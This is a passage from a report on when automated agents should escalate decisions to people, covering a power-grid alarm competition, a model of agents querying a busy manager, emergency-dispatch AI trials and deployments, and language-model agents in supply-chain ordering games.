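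An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. With less notice, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm was not selective enough. An alarm sent at the ideal time, 35 minutes ahead, earned 100 points if it named the right area and 67 if it named the wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points. An agent that completed the scenario received the full 100, so that it could never gain by failing on purpose after a well-timed warning. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score, and the cost of running the network made up the rest.

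An agent lost no points directly for raising a needless alarm, but the alarm used up budget that the agent might need later. This gave entrants a reason to save alarms for when the operator could help most.

A sensible limit depends on how much work each interruption brings. The limit of 1.5 alarms a day is far below Emerson's 288, but an alarm in the competition required the operator to study the whole situation and perhaps take over, whereas one in a refinery may need only a single adjustment.

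A hard cap can also block urgent messages. An agent with 0.9 units left could not report a blackout even if it was certain one was coming. If the hospital group used the same cap, a morning of questions about small orders could prevent the agent from asking for approval to declare a shortage. The group should therefore cap only routine questions.

### How the best agents spent their budgets

The winning entry, Xd_silly, used a neural network to predict how its actions would affect the load on each line. It considered sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the most promising ones. If one of them would relieve an overload, it sent no alarm. SupremaciaChina, which came second, relied more on rules and a list of actions that had worked before. It reacted quickly to any overload and used a trained model to judge whether an alarm was appropriate, though neither entry was a language model.

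| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one unit of budget | 1.5% | 10% |

The difference between five valid alarms and four is too small to mean much. The last row matters more, because SupremaciaChina could not call for help for a tenth of the time.

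In one January scenario this contributed to an unannounced failure. SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the network failed, too early to count, and then ran out of budget. It took many actions but did not recover. Xd_silly survived the same period with four actions and kept the network running almost to the end of the week, when it failed with enough budget left to give 20 minutes' warning.

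Some of the good alarms were partly luck. In two scenarios both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time, but Marot and colleagues think they would have sent more if they had not run out of budget. Most of the missed warnings were alarms sent too late, often just after the opponent had disconnected a major line. The researchers concluded that neither agent was yet trustworthy enough, partly because both were poor at naming the area where the failure would start.

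The competition tested how well agents could ration their alarms under a plausible limit, which the organisers had estimated. No real operators took part, so it could not show whether a person with 35 minutes' warning would have saved the network.

### Why a capable agent needs a better alarm

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sends an alarm when one line is disconnected and another is overloaded. They added it to two agents, one that never did anything and one that used simulations to choose corrective actions. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave a valid warning for 14 of the passive agent's failures, but for only 10 of the failures of the agent that used simulations.

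An overload on a damaged network almost always leads to failure if nobody corrects it, so it is a good warning sign. But a capable agent often corrects it. The rule didn't account for this and used up the budget on alarms about problems the agent was about to solve. The remaining failures were also harder to predict, because the agent had already handled the easy cases.

The researchers then improved the rule so that it simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack. It sent an alarm if a loss would cause a serious overload and no alarm had gone out recently. Valid warnings rose from 14 to 21 with the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 with the capable one. The new rule predicted more dangers to the network, but it still did not account for the agent's ability to respond to them.

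The same problem would arise in the hospital group. An alert that less than two days of fluid is left is useful if nobody else is watching the stock. Once an agent can usually arrange a transfer in time, most of these alerts are about shortages that will be resolved without the manager's help. The agent should alert her when it cannot find a workable transfer, or when the one it has found may not arrive in time. Each upgrade to the agent changes which cases those are, so the group has to retest the alarm every time.

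### Grid tools since 2021

These results are five years old. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the competition series, which the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. The 2022 and 2023 editions turned to renewable energy and carbon neutrality. The survey's own experiments compare ways of training agents to control the network, such as different rewards and sets of actions. They aim to improve how the agent acts and do not establish when it should call a person.

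The Dutch grid operator TenneT has worked on a different part of the problem, how much control-room operators have to read before making a decision. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of GridOptions, the tool that offers plans and leaves the choice to the operator. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast power flows would overload any lines. GridOptions looks for ways to prevent overloads by changing the connections inside nine substations. Each plan sets out the connections for every time step of the next day.

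GridOptions is an optimisation program, not a language model. It first calculates the flows for every permitted layout, in normal conditions and after any single piece of equipment fails. It then searches for sequences of safe layouts that balance several goals, including low line loads and few switching operations. No single balance suits every operator, so the program repeats the search with many weightings of the goals. It groups similar plans and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30 a day. The operator can compare them in a table and may have information that the program lacks.

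An operator has to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and Viebahn and colleagues warn that a new set of plans every day could cause cognitive overload. The full calculation could also take too long. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with the operators. Each evening the program calculates only how the plans on this list would perform the next day.

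The tool's developers report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but this is an early figure, and they left a detailed analysis over many days to a later article. The shortlist may also leave out the best plan for an unusual day. TenneT accepted that risk even though the tool requires only one decision an evening. The burden came from the number of unfamiliar plans behind that decision, which a count of interruptions would not have measured.

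Later research still treats simplicity as a goal. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) develops two ways of searching for next-day plans, and both weigh the number of switching actions as well as the load on the lines. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that trials of such tools were promising, but that the tools remained in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support. It also found their displays underdeveloped.

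### Several agents and one manager

In the grid competition, no agent shared its operator with other agents. A supply manager, however, may have several agents, each working on a different purchase and missing a piece of information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

Suppose an agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period it can either search old orders for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating each supplier's total price. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits for a reply. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The aim is to limit delays, searches, interruptions and demands on the manager's time, taken together.

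Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *r* be the chance that the old orders contain the answer, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

*r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

With *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 14 per cent after two. The agent should stop searching at some point, which depends on how much answering a question would burden the manager.

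In one of the paper's examples with these chances, the manager is available half the time, so a question waits two periods on average. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, as does each answer, so a successful search saves 3. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent with a question already waiting should therefore keep searching while the manager is away, as long as the chance of success is above about 3 per cent. It should give up after five failures. When it should send the question depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, but if it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

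### When asking early saves time

Wang and colleagues prove that having plenty of other work can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. An agent that still has prices to calculate can do so while the manager considers the question, so it loses little time by waiting for her answer. A search would take time away from the calculation. An agent that has finished everything else would have nothing to do while it waited, so it may do better to search first.

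Their numerical example compares two agents that differ only in whether they have one unit of work left. Each has a 50 per cent chance of finding the answer with a single search, and the manager is available half the time. Under the optimal policy, the agent with no work left searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the manager answers in 50 per cent of cases. The agent with work left asks immediately, and the manager is available to answer in half of cases. In the other half, the agent searches. Half of those searches fail, so the manager answers in another 25 per cent of cases, for a total of 75 per cent.

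Letting an agent withdraw a question has a similar effect. In the same example, an agent that must stop searching once it has asked will delay its question. If it can withdraw the question, the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, although the manager again answers 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would choose the worse design in both cases.

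### Why agents cannot rank their own questions

When several agents have questions waiting, each agent can give its own question a priority score, and the manager can answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang and colleagues use an example with three purchases to prove that no such score is always best if it depends only on the agent's own task and on facts common to all the tasks, such as how often the manager is available.

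| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, and the other agents can search while she answers one agent's question. One search finds an answer if the records contain it. The resources that searches and questions use are small enough here to leave out of the comparison.

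When only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first because the average cost is lower. If she answers A first, B's search fails 90 per cent of the time and B then waits another period, at an average cost of 0.9. If she answers B first, A's search fails 25 per cent of the time and A then waits another period, at an average cost of 1.

If there is also C, which only the manager can resolve, she should now answer B first. If she answers A first, C always waits one period, at a cost of 0.5. In 90 per cent of cases B is still waiting too, and answering it costs a further 1.5 because both B and C are delayed. The average cost is 1.85. If she answers B first, C again waits one period, but A is still waiting in only 25 per cent of cases, when the further delay costs 4.5. The average cost is then about 1.63.

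Question B should go before question A if question C is waiting, but after A otherwise, even though A and B themselves haven't changed. Fixed scores for A and B can't give the right order in both cases, so whatever sets the order needs access to all the questions.

### Putting a price on the manager's attention

Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest cost of each task if that task had a manager to itself. Then, for each pair of tasks, it calculates how much more they would cost if they had to share one manager. They call this extra cost the pairwise price of shared attention.

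Suppose two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, both can only wait for the manager, and she is available half the time. She should first answer the task with the delay cost of 4. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total cost. The policy estimates the total future cost by adding these extra costs for every pair of tasks to the separate cost of each task. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, questions and work that leads to the lowest estimate.

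The researchers tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost. The policy's cost was 0.07 per cent above that minimum on average and 1.87 per cent above it in the worst case. It was also lower than the cost of three simple rules: 18.2 per cent lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7 per cent lower than searching once and then asking, and 30.6 per cent lower than asking in random order.

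With three or four tasks, most of that saving came from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking, rather than from coordination. A simpler policy, in which each agent made that choice as though it had its own manager, cost only 1.1 per cent more on average. Coordination matters more as the queue grows. With 48 tasks, the saving over the simpler policy rose to 12.1 per cent, because the coordinated agents searched more and left the manager free for questions only she could answer.

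The study also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, make purchases in groups of four. For each purchase, it had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it had not been told. A search returned six documents, which included the limit only if the search succeeded, and the rest were distractions such as drafts and outdated versions. The model chose the right supplier all 640 times and never mistook an irrelevant document for the one with the real limit.

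The manager was a script that returned the correct limit. When it was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11.2 per cent over the simpler policy, though each setting had only ten groups and the saving varied widely between them. When the manager was always available, coordination saved 2 per cent with cheap searches and nothing with expensive ones.

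Some companies already have a simpler way to adjust when people's attention is limited. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, where staff can change the customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when few people are on duty. This requires no pairwise calculations and may provide much of the benefit for a small group of agents. The pairwise policy also needs an estimate of how often the manager is available. In a test with groups of four tasks, it did slightly worse than the simpler policy when that estimate was too low by 0.2.

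The model assumes that the manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. It also assumes that she answers one question at a time and is equally likely to be available in each period, though real managers often deal with several questions in one sitting. The assumption about correct answers matters most when the manager is busy. If she makes more mistakes as questions pile up, each new question increases both the wait and the risk of error for the others, so a price that covers only the wait is too low.

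## Emergency calls: whether human review catches errors

The cost comparison takes the supply manager's error rate, *h*, as known, but an organisation has to measure it. In emergency calls, researchers can measure human error because ambulance crews and hospitals later find out what was wrong with the patient. Researchers can compare that finding with what the software and the dispatcher each concluded during the call.

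Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software hasn't flagged it. She can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct recommendation. Her rate of agreement with the agent doesn't reveal either error. A manager who approves 98 per cent of transfers may have an excellent agent, or she may be approving them without reading them.

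### Harder cases and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that kept those skills in practice.

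Operators of automated systems lose some long-term knowledge, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also lose track of the current situation. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time for that.

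Watching the machine does not make up for the lost practice. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of them to reject.

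In the hospital group, an agent might place all the routine fluid orders for two years. The manager would see only the unusual cases, such as flooded factories and contradictory emails, and would no longer know from daily work how much fluid each ward uses. Her error rate on the agent's questions would rise, even if the formula still used the old figure for *h*.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her paper gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't measure how much worse people become.

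### An accurate alert that changed little

Dispatchers in Copenhagen still handled every call themselves, but warnings from an accurate model did not clearly improve their decisions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that analysed emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Every second, it estimated the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest, meaning the heart had stopped pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest early can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

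When the estimate passed a set threshold, the software randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert or hide it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

The researchers also compared the model with the dispatchers across all 169,049 calls it processed. Of these, 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests that had begun before a crew arrived.

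| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model found more cardiac arrests, but most of its alerts were false because cardiac arrests are rare. It wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the roughly 168,000 other calls, producing nearly 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts.

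The main comparison covered 654 real arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The alert hardly affected how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest, which took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

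The trial is good evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so recognising every arrest with the alert would have added only 9.5 points. A standard calculation from the counts puts the alert's plausible effect between about 2 points worse and 7 points better. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the software hid them.

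Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. But the dispatchers also had reason to be wary, because more than four in five alerts were false. An alert system can catch more real cases than dispatchers do and still raise too many false alarms for them to rely on its alerts alone.

Later evaluations suggest that some calls may be difficult for both people and models. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews research published between January 2021 and August 2026. In one study of a cardiac-arrest model already in use, the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. All of these could mislead a dispatcher too, which would make human review least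 useful for the arrests the model tends to miss.

### Overruling the model at the wrong time

Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. Nurses had judged that the patients in the trial needed an ambulance, but not urgently, and at least two patients were waiting when an ambulance became available.

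A machine-learning model, not a language model, estimated each patient's risk from the nurses' notes and answers to set questions. In a random half of cases, the screen marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses and chose which patient would get the first ambulance. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, or tied for the worst.

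| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Staff without the model | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model's advice | 68.3% |
| Model when confident, advised staff otherwise (calculated afterwards) | 71.8% |
| Model every time (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Unlike the alerts in Copenhagen, this advice changed decisions. Staff chose the model's preferred patient 80.9 per cent of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0 per cent when they couldn't. But when they overruled the model, they made the result worse more often than better. The gap between 68.3 and 72.2 per cent implies a net loss of about 20 correct choices for every 100 overrides.

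Nearly all of that loss came from cases where the model was confident. Letting staff overrule its uncertain recommendations lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while letting them overrule the confident ones as well lowered it by another 3.5 points. The colours were a useful guide to accuracy, since the model was right 78.5 per cent of the time when confident and 67.4 per cent when not. Yet staff followed 81.7 per cent of its confident recommendations and 80.3 per cent of its uncertain ones.

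This is a reason to use the model's confidence to decide which cases a person reviews, instead of just displaying it beside every recommendation. In Sweden, letting the model decide the high-confidence cases would have cut reviews by about half. The remaining reviews would have been no more useful, though, because staff did no better than the model on the uncertain cases either.

The trial is also a small test of Bainbridge's concern. In cases where staff worked without the advice, their performance neither improved nor declined over the study. But they still made every final decision, so they never lost the practice she thought essential.

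The trial's main difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing measurements could make it non-significant. They also stopped the trial at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. Vital signs also do not capture everything, so a nurse who has spoken to a frightened patient may have a good reason for overruling the model.

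### Prompts that lead to less help

The consequences of an error matter as much as its frequency. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls*, reported that software from the Danish company Corti listens to medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer some patients to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas. A wrong prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for a patient who needs one, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance unnecessarily.

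The live prompts began in December 2023, and GeekWire reported that the fire department's medical director credited them with increasing transfers to the nurse line. If he is right, dispatchers in Seattle act on the software's advice. But a rise in transfers doesn't show that the extra patients were safe to transfer. To find out, the city would have to follow up those patients, including any who later called again or went to hospital on their own.

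The department says the software supports its human dispatchers. FireRescue1 reports that the department used the system for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports that a city technology officer had warned the department years earlier about risks to equity. Having a dispatcher on every call did not address those risks, because a dispatcher who hears one call at a time can't see whether the prompts treat some groups of callers worse.

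### What the New Orleans system does

In New Orleans, software answers some 911 calls before any dispatcher hears them. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the service, has used an AI tool for calls about car crashes since autumn 2023. Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* quotes OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, as saying that each crash brings about 20 or more calls.

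According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI tool takes a call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. The district must also have notified responders. The tool tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns them to the queue for a person.

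If the caller answers "yes", the tool says that the district knows about the crash. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells others they may hang up. The district keeps a recording of the call. The published rule doesn't depend on the software's confidence, so it is closer to the fixed rules for rare decisions than to an escalation threshold.

According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, the tool handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash. A spokesperson said the district had audited every call in the trial phase and that all were "processed properly", but did not say what that meant. It could mean that the software followed its script, or that nobody with a separate emergency hung up.

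*New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026), a *Shreveport Times* article dated 28 July, caused a dispute over the system. Its headline continued "instead of a human". The article described a tool for repeated calls about one incident but did not mention the 200-metre limit or the condition that all operators be busy. It also contradicted itself on whether AI was answering emergency calls. National outlets ran similar stories, and Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that worried residents contacted the mayor's office and council members.

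The district objected that the reporter had never contacted it. According to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026), the newspaper's parent company agreed on 10 August to change the article and its headline, and the newspaper had apologised by the next day. The district was right that it had not replaced its staff, but the software does answer some 911 calls, and many of those callers never speak to a person.

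Fasold told Axios that if an AI were handling something on the 911 side and made a mistake, "someone could die", and that the district would never take that chance. The existing tool already carries a smaller risk of the same kind.

### A second emergency at the same place

Suppose a man collapses at a bus stop 150 metres from a reported crash, and a bystander calls 911 while all the operators are busy. The tool asks whether the call is about the crash. If the bystander says "no" or "a man has collapsed", the call goes back to the queue. The bystander loses the few seconds the question took. The district's explanation doesn't make clear whether the bystander also loses a place in the queue.

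A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A driver who sees a second collision round the corner may assume it is the one in the tool's question. Someone who sees an injured cyclist may think the injury came from the first crash. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several city blocks. If the caller hangs up, no dispatcher reviews the answer, and only the caller, who doesn't have the district's information, could have caught the error.

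But the man at the bus stop also faces a risk without the tool. If 15 callers reporting the crash are ahead in the queue, and five operators spend a minute on each call, the bystander waits about three minutes. With the tool, most of those callers hang up and the wait may be much shorter. The system is probably safer overall if mistaken answers are rare, but only the district's recordings can show how rare they are. Auditors would need to check each "yes" against other incidents reported nearby soon afterwards. The tool could also ask whether the caller can see anyone else who needs help, which would add a few seconds to each call.

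### Errors that do not reach a dispatcher

Other centres limit AI call-takers to their non-emergency lines. In Norfolk, Virginia, people still answer every 911 call, and the AI on the non-emergency line passes on any call that needs police or firefighters, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Callers can also ask for a person. In the first days after launch, staff handled about a third fewer non-emergency calls.

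The software can also make mistakes in choosing which calls to pass on. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* describes a similar system in Craighead County. The system sends callers straight to a dispatcher if they use words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". Early on, it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, when the county would have sent an officer. Dispatchers now take such errors to administrators, who correct them or refer them to the programmer. Dispatchers could not have prevented the original mistake, because the system hadn't passed the calls to them.

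When FOX 13 Seattle tested the non-emergency line in Snohomish County, Washington, by reporting a car parked in a fire lane, the AI took the details and said a dispatcher would review them (*Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*). This review after the call lets the dispatcher catch a wrong classification, but only if the AI's summary includes the detail that makes it wrong.

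### Checking first or sending help at once

Some cars, phones and watches can automatically call for help when their sensors detect what looks like a crash. Other sudden movements, such as dropping a phone, can also trigger these calls. A company can have its staff speak to the people involved before contacting the emergency services, or let the device call the emergency number directly. Direct calls save time in a real crash, but emergency operators then have to sort out the false ones, which takes attention they need for other calls.

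In an invented example, 10 of every 100 automatic crash notifications are real, and checking each one takes two minutes. Sending an ambulance to all 100 causes 90 needless trips. Checking first avoids most of those trips but delays help to the ten real crashes by two minutes each. If the devices call the emergency number directly and operators do the checking, the checks also take 200 minutes of the operators' time.

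Calls are difficult to judge when nobody answers. Suppose this happens in five of the ten real crashes, because people are hurt, and in 20 of the 90 false ones, because the phone is lying on a road. Five of the 25 silent calls are then real, twice the average rate. If the centre sends an ambulance to every silent call, and to others only if someone confirms a crash, it makes 20 needless trips instead of 90. Where ambulances are plentiful, the centre could also send one immediately and recall it if someone says all is well.

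The Copenhagen trial provides measured figures for a similar choice. If dispatchers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and decided about 20 seconds sooner in the others. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Those extra dispatches may be justified when a life is at stake, though recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival. In the Swedish trial, where patients were already waiting for an ambulance, each needless trip could have delayed someone else's care.

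### Reviewing language-model agents

Neither trial used a language model. Two of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed did, and both relied on written scenarios or simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5 per cent of the time, rising to 93.8 per cent when the paramedics were unanimous. Such a test shows how often a model agrees with paramedics, but not whether a busy dispatcher would notice its mistakes.

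Of the experiments described so far, the classroom inventory game by Baek and colleagues comes closest to testing human review, but its participants faced no emergency. They read reasoning with each recommendation. This may help a reviewer find a mistake, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing, and the game did not separate the two effects.

An organisation can measure this using the method of the two dispatch trials. The hospital group could hide the agent's recommendation for a random tenth of the transfers it escalates until the manager has made her own choice. Comparing the results with those of the other escalated transfers would show whether seeing the recommendation improves her decisions or only makes her agree with it. The group would need many transfers to detect a small difference, but the manager would meanwhile get some of the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended.

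## Reliability of agents that forecast demand and order supplies

When an agent orders supplies, its supplier sees that order as demand. If the supplier also uses an agent, that agent may treat a mistaken order as real demand and place an even more mistaken order with the next company. An agent that orders sensibly when tested alone can still do badly in a supply chain.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

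Researchers often study ordering with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that management schools have used for decades. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and every other player decides how many to order from the next company in the chain. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1.

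Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game. That one change usually sets off the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the retailer up to the factory.

As a simplified example without the delays, suppose each company replaces what it has just sold and also keeps a buffer equal to its latest week's sales. While customers buy four cases a week, every company orders four. When customers buy eight, the retailer orders eight replacements plus four more to raise its buffer from four to eight. The wholesaler sees an order for 12 and can't tell that a third of it is a one-off. It orders 12 replacements plus eight for its own buffer, and the distributor and factory react the same way.

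| | Before the change | Week of the change | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Customer demand doubled, but the factory brewed 17 times as much as before and then nothing for five weeks, even though every company followed a reasonable rule. In the full game, the delays make these swings larger, because a player who runs short often forgets the beer already on its way and orders it again.

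### Language models in every role

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in a supply chain game to language models. The four agents in a game ran the same model, and each placed its own orders without a person checking them. The researchers averaged costs over 30 repetitions of the game and compared them with the records of more than 100 students from 12 cohorts at Georgia Tech.

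In the best set-up, agents running a small Qwen model had a spending limit and were told the current week's customer demand. Their average cost over 20 weeks was $652, 80 per cent below the students' average of $3,207.

The students' average is a weak benchmark, though. The researchers excluded one team's cost of $208,920 as an anomaly. The other 11 teams' costs ranged from about $700 to $8,800, and a few very bad games pulled the average up. The median team's cost was $1,735. The best agents' costs were 62 per cent lower than that, but only 6 per cent lower than the best team's. GPT-5 mini with no extra help incurred costs of $2,142, a third below the students' average, yet seven of the 11 teams did better. Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers played about as well as students, so the small number of very uneven games is probably a bigger problem than the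 use of students as players.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 80 per cent figure. The paper's text names the winning model as Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists the same results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The instructions also told each agent that it was playing the Beer Distribution Game, and the test used the game's standard demand pattern. Both are widely published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

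The agents' performance depended heavily on what information the researchers gave them. Sharing the current week's customer demand with every agent cut costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 38 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone.

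Rewording the goal also changed costs. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent when the instruction changed from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Long and colleagues describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but their table shows costs rising by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen. A company that edits an ordering agent's instructions should therefore test the agent again, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

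Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 could not play reliably because they broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 per cent of cases, according to the 2026 paper. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues on the same experiments, describes these failures as decisions in the wrong format. Ordinary software can reject an order in the wrong format and request another, but it will let through a bad order in the right format.

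### Different results from identical games

A model with a low average cost can still have runs that are expensive for the company using it. The researchers therefore ran 30 games of 25 weeks for each of three models, with the same customers, instructions and starting stock every time. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

| | Average cost | Worst run | Spread between runs |
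|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |

GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick each had a worst run that cost more than twice the model's average. Consistent results did not guarantee low costs either. In the 20-week games, GPT-4o mini had the smallest spread of the models tested, 13 per cent, but its average cost was more than double the students'.

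Long and colleagues call the pattern behind these figures agent bullwhip, meaning that an agent's inconsistency between runs grows along the supply chain and over time. To measure it, they take one company's order in one week, such as the distributor's in week 15, and calculate its variance across the 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs if this variance is larger for companies further up the chain or grows from week to week at the same company. With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while those of the distributor and factory differed widely, and more so late in the game.

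The ordinary bullwhip effect refers to swings from week to week within a single run. A fixed formula that overreacts to demand would show this effect but no agent bullwhip, because its swings would be the same in every run.

### How small inconsistencies grow

Orders can vary because customers behave differently or because the agent does. The researchers separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

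variance of orders = variance due to demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

They call the growth of the second part along the chain "decision bullwhip". To observe it directly, they held customer demand at four cases every week. Ordering four cases each week would have been enough, but orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew larger further up the chain and over time.

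A simplified mathematical model explains the growth. Each company forecasts demand by combining its previous forecast with its customer's latest order, which gets a weight of *λ*. It then aims to have *θ* weeks of forecast demand in stock or on the way, and its agent adds a random error to this target, with standard deviation *σ*. Each company further up the chain multiplies the variance it receives by at least

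*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

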